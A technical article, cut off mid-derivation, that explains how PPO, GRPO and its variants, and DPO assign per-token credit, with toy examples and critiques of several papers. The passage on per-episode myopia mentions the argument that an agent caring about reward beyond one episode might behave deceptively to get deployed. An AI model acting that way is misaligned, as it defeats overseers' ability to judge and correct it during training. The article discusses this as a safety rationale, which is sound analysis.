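# How PPO, GRPO, DPO and process rewards assign credit to single tokens, and what foresight they train

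## What it means to credit a token for the score of a whole response

In reinforcement learning for language models, credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token of a response contributed to the response's score. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model writes one token at a time. During training, the model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The grader may be a program that checks the final answer, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to imitate human preferences. It usually gives the complete response a single score, called a response-level reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But the algorithm changes a response's probability by changing the probabilities of its tokens, and a response can contain thousands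 of them.

Several methods turn the single score into an adjustment for each token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for training assistants, adds a network that predicts the final score from an unfinished response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that network and compares several responses to the same prompt. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this change as a turning point for reasoning models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, and process reward models score intermediate steps. The methods differ in how much a token's later consequences affect its own update.

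### Writing as a sequence of choices

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions and rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) applies it to text. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, or rule for picking actions, is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary given the prefix. The prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next state, because the token is added to the end of the prefix. The response ends when the model produces its end-of-sequence token, which earns the reward for the whole response, while all earlier tokens earn zero.

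The general theory also has a discount factor, γ, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ. Shen and colleagues set γ to 1 for text. A response always ends, so the rewards cannot add up to infinity, and a correct answer should not count for less because the working took longer.

To illustrate these definitions, suppose a model writes responses of two tokens. The first is A or B, with probability 0.5 each. The second is c, which earns a reward of 1, or d, which earns 0. The model writes c with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. Neither A nor B earns a reward itself, but A is the better first token because it is more likely to lead to c.

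### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the average reward J over prompts x and sampled responses y. The obstacle is that the weights influence J only through the probabilities of responses, and nobody can list all the responses. An identity from calculus gets around this: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. That turns the gradient of an average into the average of a gradient, which a trainer can estimate from samples. The probability of a response is also the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. With sₜ for the prefix and yₜ for the token that follows it, the result is

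∇J = E[ R(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

where π is the policy, R the reward and E the average over samples. This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of his course on training from human feedback, puts it in words: for each token, compute the direction that makes the token more likely, then scale it by how good the token was. That scale is the token weight. The methods differ mainly in how they compute it, and in how they limit the size of an update.

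In the formula above the weight is the full reward of the response, the same for every token. One refinement looks obvious. A token cannot alter rewards that came before it, so its weight need only contain the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that token to the end. Dropping the earlier rewards leaves the average gradient as it was. They are already settled when the model samples the token, so they act as a constant, and a constant times ∇ log π averages to zero over the next-token distribution:

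Σ π · ∇ log π = Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one, and one does not change with the weights.

This refinement changes nothing when a response has a single reward at the end, because there are no earlier rewards to drop and the return-to-go equals R at every position. Jang (2026) concludes in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that the estimator is therefore the same whether one treats the whole response as one action or each token as an action. He was correcting his earlier statement that the token-by-token version has variance that grows quadratically with length. In the worst case the variance does grow quadratically, but this is due to the length of the response and happens in both versions. Both sum the same T token terms, and the variance of that sum contains T variances and T(T−1)/2 covariances.

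Even the simplest policy gradient uses a signal that spans the whole response. But within a single response, that signal doesn't show which tokens contributed to the reward.

### Values, baselines and advantages

A perfectly informed trainer would use three quantities. The value V of a prefix is the expected return when the model continues from there. The Q-value Q is the expected return if the model chooses a given next token and then continues. The advantage, Q minus V, measures how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point. According to *TPPO* (2026), a paper on PPO's value estimates, the sign of the advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers the token's probability, and its size determines how strongly.

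In the miniature example, V(start) is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Choosing A raises the expected reward to 0.8, an advantage of +0.3, while choosing B lowers it to 0.2, an advantage of −0.3. After A, token c raises the expected reward from 0.8 to 1, an advantage of +0.2, while d lowers it to 0, an advantage of −0.8. After B, the advantages are +0.8 for c and −0.2 for d. Token c therefore gets four times as much credit after B as after A, because the reward was already likely after A but not after B.

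| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 0.4 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| A d | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| B c | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| B d | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The last column is a useful check. Since adding a token to the prefix is deterministic, the Q-value of a token is the value of the longer prefix, and the advantage is the change in V from one prefix to the next. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on credit for single tokens, uses this to describe credit assignment as a budget. The changes along any response add up to the reward minus V(start), and the trainer has to distribute that sum over the positions. In the miniature, the sum is +0.5 for a response with reward 1 and −0.5 for a response with reward 0. Splitting it evenly would give the right total but the wrong advantage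 for every token.

An advantage depends on both the policy and the token. If training raised the probability of c after B to 0.8 as well, B would be as good an opening as A, and both advantages would be zero.

Using advantages in place of raw rewards changes the noise in the gradient but not its average. V is one instance of a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before it becomes a weight. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled token drops out of the average gradient by the same argument that removed past rewards. Let p be the probability of A, and hold the second-token probabilities fixed. The average reward is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), so its gradient with respect to p is 0.6. Each sampled response gives an estimate of this gradient, equal to the gradient of log-probability times the weight. At p = 0.5, the gradient of log-probability is +2 when the model writes A and −2 when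 it writes B. With the raw reward as weight, the estimates average 0.6 with a variance of 1.64. Subtracting the baseline 0.5 keeps the average and cuts the variance to 0.64. With the true advantages, every estimate is exactly 0.6, though the variance vanishes only because this is an even choice between two tokens. Computing the true advantages for a real model would require averaging over every possible continuation, so practical methods approximate them or, like GRPO, assign the same advantage to every token in a response.

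Trainers often keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. The penalty for each sampled token is a coefficient β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Averaged over sampled responses, the penalties add up to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, so they are called the KL penalty. If the trainer subtracts these penalties from the token rewards, the rewards for tokens before the last are no longer exactly zero, and returns-to-go begin to differ from position to position.

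Trainers often take several update steps on one batch of responses. Because the model changes with each step, they multiply each token's term by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the batch. Clipping removes the token's gradient once this ratio has moved more than a set limit, typically 10 to 20 percent, from 1 in the direction the advantage favours.

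### What next-token prediction leaves out

A model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict existing text. At each position, the loss is the negative log-probability the model gave to the token that came next. The gradient has the same form as the policy gradient, except that the tokens come from the text and each has weight 1, regardless of how good the continuation is or how hard it is to predict.

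This does not train the model to prefer a token because the tokens after it are easier to predict. Suppose half the texts in a corpus begin with A and half with B, that c always follows A, and that c and d are equally common after B. A model that has learned these frequencies has no loss at the second position after A and an average loss of 0.69 after B. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 would not reduce the loss at the second position, because the trainer feeds in the true first token whatever the model predicted. It would increase the average loss at the first position from 0.69 to 1.20.

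This arrangement is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, say that people often conflate it with autoregressive generation, in which the model's own tokens become its later inputs. As a result of teacher forcing, pretraining does not reward tokens for making the future easier to predict, a property that the Alignment Forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls consequence-blindness. The property depends on the training text being causally independent of the model, and the post notes that it weakens once a model's own output enters the corpus.

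Reward training removes that independence altogether. Each sampled token becomes part of the input for everything after it, and the score of the resulting response becomes that token's weight in training. For this reason, Murphy and a co-author, writing on the same forum, expected feedback on whole completions to end next-token myopia, which they define as choosing each token using only what the model learned by reducing loss on that token.

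### Two routes from later tokens to earlier positions

Murphy says that plain pretraining gives no obvious incentive to look past the next token, while *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that pretraining optimizes accuracy over the entire sequence. Both are right, because later tokens can affect an earlier position in two ways, only one of which requires rewards.

The route described so far goes through the token weight. The reward for c multiplies the gradient of A's log-probability, which changes how often the model writes A.

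The other route runs through attention. A transformer, the network behind current language models, computes a stack of hidden states at every position, and attention lets later positions draw on keys and values, vectors computed from the earlier hidden states. Training sends gradients back along the same connections. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the contribution of position i to the pretraining gradient, up to a constant, as

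∇ᵢ ℓᵢ + Σ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ (sum over all j > i)

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and ∇ᵢ the gradient with respect to the weights as position i uses them. The term on the left improves the position's own prediction. The sum improves the keys and values it leaves behind for later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the terms in the sum off-diagonal and define myopic training as gradient descent without them. They give the name pre-caching to the computation of features that are useless for the present prediction and useful later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a complication: all positions share the same weights, so a feature that helps at one position can also turn up at another where nothing called for it.

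A toy model in the comments under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* shows which parts of a network are trained by the loss on a later prediction. One shared component builds a representation of the input. A first head uses it to predict the next item, and a second head uses it, together with the true next item, to predict the one after. The shared component serves both heads, so if its capacity is limited, it will lose some accuracy on one prediction to improve the other. The first head is trained only on its own prediction, since its output never reaches the second. The post describes models as sacrificing next-token accuracy without mentioning limited capacity, but the commenter seems right to include that condition. The true conditional probabilities minimize the loss at every position at once, so a network with enough capacity to represent them all would not have to sacrifice accuracy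 at any position.

Prediction and preparation for later tokens do appear to compete for capacity in real networks. Monea and colleagues trained transformers of 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters with an extra position after every input token. The extra position makes the prediction, and the input position stores what later positions need. Loss on held-out text fell at every size, by 0.068 at the largest. Much of this came from the additional computation, since a control with the extra position but without the separate roles lowered loss by 0.048. The remaining difference of about 0.02 showed up at all five sizes. Most of these were single runs, though three repetitions at 131 million parameters confirmed the advantage over the control. This is decent evidence of competition, but it also suggests that the effect on loss is small.

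Like ordinary next-token training, reward training sends gradients from later tokens back through attention, but it also weights each token's own gradient by a score based on the reward. When the model writes token A and then token c, the gradient from c changes how the network processes A once A is in the context, but only the weight on A itself credits the decision to write A.

### Three senses of foresight

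The horizon of the training signal is how far past a token the rewards counted in its weight extend. You can read it from the algorithm's formula. The weight on A includes the reward for c when γ = 1, but not when γ = 0. With γ = 0, A and B both have a Q-value of zero, so their advantages are zero and training never teaches the model to prefer A. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses the term "time-limited myopic" for an agent with a discount factor of zero, and says such an agent is appealing because it would never imitate a person badly now to make later imitation easier.

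In *AI safety via market making*, Evan Hubinger distinguishes per-step from per-episode myopia. An agent with per-step myopia considers only the reward of the present step, which here is a single token. An agent with per-episode myopia may give up reward at one step to gain more at another, but only within the same episode, which here is a single response. A response-level reward is therefore myopic per episode but not per step, because it credits a token for the score of the whole response but not for how the model does on later prompts. Hubinger argues that reinforcement learning probably needs the per-episode limit, since an agent that cared about reward in other episodes might behave deceptively in one to get deployed and collect more reward in the rest. Limiting the training signal this way does not guarantee the same limit in the trained model, which may generalize in ways that its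 training goal did not call for.

Outcome-sensitive choice is a learned tendency to pick tokens that lead to higher reward later, whatever computation produces it. The miniature model acquires this tendency when training raises the probability of A. A single stored number that biases the model towards A at the start of a response is enough, so the model need not represent c when it writes A.

Internal planning also requires the model to represent a later token or goal internally, and that representation must causally affect the tokens written before it. In the miniature, the model would have a representation of c active before the first token, and altering it would change the probability of A. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a model plans internally, as Murphy and his co-author conceded about their 2022 test of whether fine-tuned models steer away from toxic answers. Planning does not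 require a long training signal. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that next-token prediction rewards a language model for working out what might come later, just as working out the replies to each candidate move helps someone predict the next move in the record of a strong chess game.

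## Derivation: GRPO gives every token the same advantage

We could compute the true advantages in the miniature example because we knew every probability in it. When we train a real model, we have only sampled responses and their scores. GRPO uses these to compute one number for each response, called a broadcast advantage, and weights every token in the response by it. In the response A d, the good token A therefore gets the same negative weight as the bad token d. The average update is still correct in the plainest version of GRPO, but several common refinements change it.

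### From a group of scores to token weights

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping PPO's critic, the network that predicts the final score from an unfinished response. The critic is usually about as large as the policy itself, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. And since the reward model usually scores only the last token, a critic that is accurate at every token is hard to train. GRPO takes these steps instead:

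1. Sample a group of G responses to one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Score each response, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Subtract the mean reward of the group from each reward.
4. Divide each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. Copy the resulting number to every token of the response.

Every token of response i therefore has the weight

wᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

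When rewards are 1 or 0 and k of the G responses are correct, each token's weight is √((G − k)/k) in a correct response and −√(k/(G − k)) in a wrong one. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives these formulas. With one correct response out of four, the weights are +1.73 and −0.58. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

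The training objective multiplies these weights by the importance ratios, with clipping, then averages over the tokens of each response and then over the group. The KL penalty is a separate term of the loss, so it does not affect these weights. This kind of training on about 144,000 questions raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

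### Broadcasting is ordinary REINFORCE

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage because the reward comes only at the end. As the previous section showed, REINFORCE then weights every token by the same reward R, and subtracting the same baseline from every weight leaves the weights equal.

Rewards along the way would make the advantage vary between tokens. *PAMT* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a translation model with both kinds of reward. The scores for the format and the final translation count in full toward every token's return-to-go, while a reward for a reasoning step does not count toward the return-to-go of later tokens. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO with step rewards, in which the weights vary along the response. A discount would also make the advantage vary. With γ = 0.99, only about 0.00004 of the final reward would count toward the return-to-go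 of a token 1,000 positions before the end. GRPO has no discount, so the full final reward counts for every token, and the horizon of the training signal runs from each token to the end of the response.

### Single weights are wrong, but the average update is right

Suppose for the moment that the trainer knows V(start), the model's expected reward on the question, and subtracts exactly that. Every token then has the weight R − V(start), whereas its true advantage is Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ). Adding and subtracting the same quantities splits the weight into three parts:

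R − V(start) = [Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)] + [R − Q(sₜ, yₜ)] + [V(sₜ) − V(start)]

These are the true advantage, a luck term and a prefix term.

The luck term, R − Q, is the reward of this response minus Q, the average reward of all responses that continue from the same prefix and token. It therefore averages to zero over those responses.

The prefix term, V(sₜ) − V(start), measures how much the earlier tokens had already raised or lowered the expected reward. It need not be zero. But it is settled before the model samples yₜ, so it drops out of the average gradient, as past rewards did in the previous section. What remains is

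E[(R − V(start)) · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)] = E[(Q(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)]

This holds at each position, and so for the whole response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proves it for any baseline that depends only on the question and the prefix.

Both errors occur in the miniature. Its V(start) is 0.5, so every token gets +0.5 in a response with reward 1 and −0.5 in a response with reward 0.

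| Token and response | Weight | True advantage | Luck term | Prefix term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in "A c" | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0 |
| A in "A d" | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| c in "A c" | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.3 |
| d in "A d" | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.3 |

In "A d", the update makes A less likely, although A was the better opening, because the model happened to write d next. It does this only one time in five. The other four times it writes c, and A gets a weight of +0.5. The average weight on A is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3, which is its true advantage.

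For the second token, the average weights differ from the true advantages. After A, token c always gets +0.5 and d always gets −0.5, both 0.3 too high because A had already raised the expected reward. This excess cancels only when the weights are multiplied by the gradients of log-probability and averaged. With respect to the probability of c, that gradient is 1/0.8 = 1.25 when the model writes c and −1/0.2 = −5 when it writes d, so an extra 0.3 on both tokens contributes 0.8 × 1.25 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 5 × 0.3 = 0. The average gradient at this position is therefore 1.0 with either the broadcast weights or the true advantages.

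GRPO therefore trains the model to prefer A because c tends to follow it, even though the method has no information about single tokens. In the terms of the previous section, it trains outcome-sensitive choice. The proof requires that the responses come from the current policy, that the baseline not depend on the response it applies to, and that nothing rescale the weights in a way that depends on the response. In practice, GRPO violates all of these conditions to some degree.

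### The group mean and the standard deviation

A real trainer estimates V(start) by the mean reward of the group. That mean includes the response's own reward, so the baseline does depend on the response. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool, van Hoof and Welling described in 2019 and Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language models in 2024, removes the dependence by subtracting the mean of the other responses only. As *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows, the two weights differ by a constant factor:

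rᵢ − mean of all = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − mean of the others)

In a group of four with one correct response, the correct response gets an advantage of +0.75 with the ordinary mean and +1 with the leave-one-out mean. Each wrong response gets −0.25 with the ordinary mean and −0.33 with leave-one-out. The ordinary mean therefore multiplies every leave-one-out advantage by 0.75 in a group of four, and by 0.98 in a group of 64. This departure from the conditions is harmless because the factor is the same for every group of a given size, so a larger learning rate makes up for it.

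If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. Dividing by it makes a small gain in p count about five times as much on a very hard or very easy question as on one the model gets right half the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, GRPO does gradient ascent on the average of 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), rather than on the average of p.

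*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which leaves out the standard deviation. *DisCO* (2025) argues that a difficulty bias remains, because each question's update still contains the factor p(1 − p), which is largest for questions of medium difficulty. The disagreement is mostly about what to call a bias. The gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average gradient of log-probability over correct responses and the average over wrong ones. The factor is therefore part of the true gradient of average accuracy, not an error in Dr. GRPO's estimate of it, though someone may want to maximize something other than average accuracy. Dividing by the standard deviation turns p(1 − p) into its square root, which does change the objective.

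Dividing by the standard deviation has little effect on credit within a response, because it scales the advantage of every token of every response in the group by the same positive number. With 0-or-1 rewards, it also leaves the direction of the average update for a question unchanged, whatever the group size, since that update always points along the same difference between correct and wrong responses. It only changes how much the question counts relative to others.

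### Response length

The division by response length is more serious. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group, which divides each token's weight by the number of tokens in its response. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens and w = +1, and a wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and w = −1. Each token then has an effective weight of +0.01 in the correct answer and −0.001 in the wrong one. If the wrong answer had also stopped at 100 tokens, each of its tokens would have had an effective weight of −0.01.

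Length depends on the tokens the model chooses, so this divisor does not drop out of the average the way a baseline does. GRPO behaves as if the reward for a response were w divided by the response's length. If w is −1, a wrong answer's reward improves from −0.01 to −0.001 when it grows from 100 to 1,000 tokens, and an early token that leads to the longer answer gets credit for that improvement. Among correct answers, shorter ones get a higher reward. Each token still gets credit for consequences up to the end of the response, but those consequences now include the response's length.

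*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the length. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Wrong answers on the test sets were substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. Dr. GRPO also drops the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the length divisor, but the results match the formula's prediction. The paper also found the length divisor in the PPO code of five widely used open-source projects, although PPO's formula does not call for it. It notes that the divisor may partly explain why responses lengthen during reinforcement learning, which people often take as a sign of emerging reasoning.

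Other evidence is weaker. *R²PO* (2026) compared answers to 100 GSM8K questions before training and after 100 steps of GRPO. Correct answers stayed at 212 tokens, and wrong ones went from 281 to 295. The change and the sample are both small, and the questions the model still gets wrong after training may be the harder ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same argument about diluted penalties. In its experiments, a supervised method trained on correct and wrong responses also produced longer outputs than one trained on correct responses alone.

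DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same divisor whichever response it belongs to. Huang and colleagues think this overcorrects, because wrong answers are often longer than correct ones and then dominate the update. Their remedy, Balanced Aggregation, averages separately over all tokens of the correct responses and all tokens of the wrong responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses of each kind.

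The table compares these rules for a group with two correct and two wrong responses. In each row, every token of the long wrong response has a weight of −1. The last column compares the summed weights of all correct and all wrong tokens.

| Rule | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 300 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Correct : wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +10 | +3.3 | −5 | −1 | 1 : 1 |
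| DAPO | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 : 3 |
| Dr. GRPO | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 : 3 |
| Balanced Aggregation | +3 | +3 | −1 | −1 | 1 : 1 |

Plain REINFORCE also has the 1 : 3 imbalance that Huang and colleagues call a bias, because a longer response has more tokens and each gets the full weight. The imbalance is therefore not a bias in the statistical sense. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, so it keeps the REINFORCE gradient up to scale. DAPO's divisor varies with the lengths in each group, so it only approximates that gradient, again up to scale. Balanced Aggregation departs from the unbiased gradient to try to make training steadier.

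The benefit of Balanced Aggregation is less clear than its derivation. Huang and colleagues trained two models, of 7 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems, with groups of 16 responses. Balanced Aggregation had the highest average accuracy at the final step in three of the four settings, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points over the next best rule, and the highest peak accuracy in two. Averaging over all tokens generally worked better than averaging within each response for the larger model, and worse for the smaller one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's greater variation in response length and the smaller model's wider gap in length between correct and wrong answers. *λ-GRPO* (2025) treats GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO as members of one family and, instead of requiring a rule chosen by hand, learns a parameter that favours longer or shorter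 responses.

All these rules change how responses count against each other. Within a response, every token still has the same weight.

### Clipping by token or by response

The importance ratio can make token weights differ within a response. *DeepSeekMath* took a single update step per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. With more steps per batch, the ratios spread out. Suppose that in a correct response with w = +1, an earlier step has raised one token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13 and lowered another's from 0.50 to 0.45. Their ratios are 1.3 and 0.9. With a clipping limit of 20 percent, the first token contributes nothing to the update, and the second has a weight of 0.9. The weights differ because the probabilities moved by different amounts, not because one token helped more than the other.

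A token's ratio also corrects only for the change in that token's probability. It does not account for the new policy's different probabilities of reaching the prefix and of continuing from it. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens in the response, but the product soon becomes unusable as responses get longer. For example, 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 each give a product of about 21,000.

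Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team proposed in 2025, takes the geometric mean of the ratios in a response:

(ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratio_T)^(1/T)

For the two tokens above, GSPO's ratio is √(1.3 × 0.9) ≈ 1.08. Clipping applies to the whole response, so both tokens stay in the update with equal weights or both drop out. Taking the root keeps the ratio manageable, but the ratio is then no longer the exact correction. GSPO thus removes weight differences between tokens that didn't reflect credit, but it adds no information about which token earned the reward.

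### What responses with the same opening reveal

The scores of a group do contain some information about single tokens when several responses begin alike. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO already uses it. Suppose that m responses in a group share a token at the same prefix. The gradient of that token's log-probability is the same in all m of them, so their weights simply add up:

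Σ (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r) = m × (average reward of the m responses − mean(r)) / std(r)

The update is therefore the same as if GRPO had scored the shared token by the average reward of the responses that pass through it. That average estimates Q from sampled continuations, as some process reward models are designed to do.

In a group from the miniature consisting of A c, A c, A d and B d, the mean reward is 0.5. Without the division by the standard deviation, A gets +0.5 twice and −0.5 once, so the two positive advantages outweigh the penalty A wrongly receives for the d in "A d", leaving a total of +0.5. The same total follows from the average reward of the three responses beginning with A, which is 2/3, or 1/6 above the group's mean, and 3 × 1/6 = 0.5.

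The equivalence holds for DAPO's averaging over all tokens and for one update step per batch. With the original division by each response's own length, copies of a shared token are divided by different lengths, and the sum no longer reduces to an average reward. The responses must also match token for token from the start. Once two responses differ in one word, every later token gets only its own response's score, unless a third response matches one of them beyond that point. Sullivan and Koller report that shared openings were very common when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with groups of 6 and of 36. Because matches must begin at the first token, the extra detail in credit is concentrated near the beginning of responses.

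They regard one result of this as a defect. In their example, three of six responses begin with the tokens JKL. One of the three has a high reward, but the other two lower the average enough that JKL gets a negative net weight, even though it opened a successful response. They propose a normalization that accounts for how many responses share each step, and report faster training and better scores with it. The negative weight is correct if JKL usually leads to below-average rewards, because its advantage is then negative despite one good ending. But an average over three samples may easily be wrong.

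### The charge of failed credit assignment

In *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove that GRPO gives every token of a response the same weight. They call this a "fundamental credit assignment failure" and conclude that GRPO distinguishes good responses from bad ones but not good tokens from bad ones within a response. They write that when a response succeeds because of one correct step in the middle, GRPO reinforces its preamble and filler as strongly as that step.

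This is right for a single response but not for the average update. The paper's own derivation shows that subtracting any quantity fixed by the prefix leaves the average gradient unchanged. V(start) is such a quantity, so using it in place of V(sₜ) makes individual weights less accurate but doesn't change the average gradient. The paper later calls GRPO exact for single-turn generation. If a piece of filler makes no difference to the outcome, its true advantage is zero, so its reinforcement in good responses and its suppression in bad ones should cancel, though how completely they cancel in a real training run would have to be measured.

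Their objection to GRPO in multi-turn conversations has the same flaw. With a reward at every turn, they find a bias that grows as the conversation goes on, made up of the rewards already received plus the difference between the current V and V(start). Both parts are fixed before the model acts, so they too vanish from the average gradient and only add noise.

Their experiment measured rank, roughly the number of independent directions in a set of vectors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses, recorded each response's gradient in selected layers, and stacked these gradients into a matrix with one row per response. They report that the effective rank, which counts weak directions only partially, stayed near 2 for every group size. They attribute this to the weights within a group summing to zero and the uniform credit within each response.

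The measurement may well be sound, but it supports much less than they conclude. Two responses cannot span more than two directions, so the result for groups of 2 is nearly guaranteed. The zero-sum rule constrains the weights, not the gradients, and multiplying eight unrelated gradients by nonzero weights leaves them unrelated. Unequal weights do lower the effective rank, from 8 to 3.5 in a group of eight with one correct response, even if the gradients have equal length and point in unrelated directions. The rest of the drop presumably comes from similarity between responses to the same question, as Mishra and colleagues also hypothesize. They did not compare against a method that gives tokens separate weights, so the experiment cannot show that uniform credit is the cause. Their groups were also small compared with the 64 responses in *DeepSeekMath*, where each update combined many questions.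 In their own runs, the model learned faster with larger groups even though the rank stayed constant.

The analysis also leaves out the division by response length, the part of standard GRPO that most clearly gives tokens credit for the wrong thing.

The shared advantage is still a noisy estimate of each token's own advantage. Suppose the model answers a question correctly about half the time, and a certain token raises its chance by one percentage point. The token's true advantage is 0.01, but in any one response its weight is roughly +0.5 or −0.5. The error of an average over n responses is about 0.5/√n, so it takes 2,500 responses containing that token at that prefix to bring the error down to 0.01. A handful of responses is enough for a token that settles the outcome. Long prefixes almost never recur 2,500 times, so GRPO can learn such small effects only to the extent that the network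 generalizes across similar prefixes.

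## Derivation: PPO's value head and per-token KL penalty

PPO is designed to replace this averaging with predictions from a learned critic, which estimates V at every prefix. If the critic has learned from similar prefixes that a token raises the chance of success by one percentage point, PPO can credit the token with roughly that amount in a single response. PPO also usually subtracts the KL penalty from the rewards, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. This changes how much the penalties on later tokens affect the update to an earlier token.

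### The reward at each token

In PPO for human feedback, which Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022 to train OpenAI's InstructGPT, every token earns a reward. Lambert gives the rewards in a response of T tokens as

rₜ = −β · uₜ for t < T

r_T = R − β · u_T

where R is the reward model's score for the whole response and uₜ is the log-ratio, log π(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ | sₜ). Common values of β run from 0.01 to 0.1. The log-ratio is negative when the policy gives a token less probability than the reference model does, so a single penalty can turn out to be a small bonus, though the average penalty at a prefix is never negative.

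The reward model computes a score at every position. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, shows that the code keeps only the score at the last token. The code also sets the discount γ to 1, so each return-to-go is an undiscounted sum. Responses were 24 tokens long, and the code gave a fixed score of −1 to any response without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. A missing full stop near the end therefore lowered the return-to-go of every token in the response.

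With β = 0.1, a three-token response with log-ratios 0.1, 0.0 and 2.0 and a score of 1 has rewards of −0.01, 0 and 0.8. Its returns-to-go are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80.

### Training the critic

The critic is usually a language model with a value head, an output layer that gives one number at each position instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Some implementations attach the value head to the policy, but a separate critic is common. Training then needs four models: the policy, critic, reference model and reward model. If each has 7 billion parameters, Lambert estimates that their weights alone take up about 56 gigabytes.

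After the policy has written a batch of responses, the trainer computes an advantage estimate Âₜ for every token, in a way explained below. The critic's target at each prefix is

Ĝₜ = Âₜ + V_old(sₜ)

where V_old is the critic's prediction when the policy wrote the batch. Training then minimizes the squared difference between the new prediction and this fixed target. Many implementations also clip the critic's predictions to keep them from moving far in one round.

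In the simplest setting, the critic's target is the return-to-go of the sampled response. The mean minimizes squared error, so if four of five responses beginning with A earn 1 and the fifth earns 0, the critic's best prediction after A is 0.8. The critic learns this average even though each target comes from a single response. Like GRPO's policy, it has to generalize across similar prefixes, but its only task is to predict the return.

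The critic's starting point matters because its early predictions affect the policy's updates. InstructGPT started its critic from the reward model, whose outputs are at least on the right scale. The 2019 code set the value head's weights to zero, so its critic initially predicted 0 everywhere. Many trainers now train the critic for a while before updating the policy.

### From prediction errors to token weights

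Adding a token to the prefix gives the critic something new to judge. The prediction error at that token is the reward it earned plus the critic's new prediction, minus the old one:

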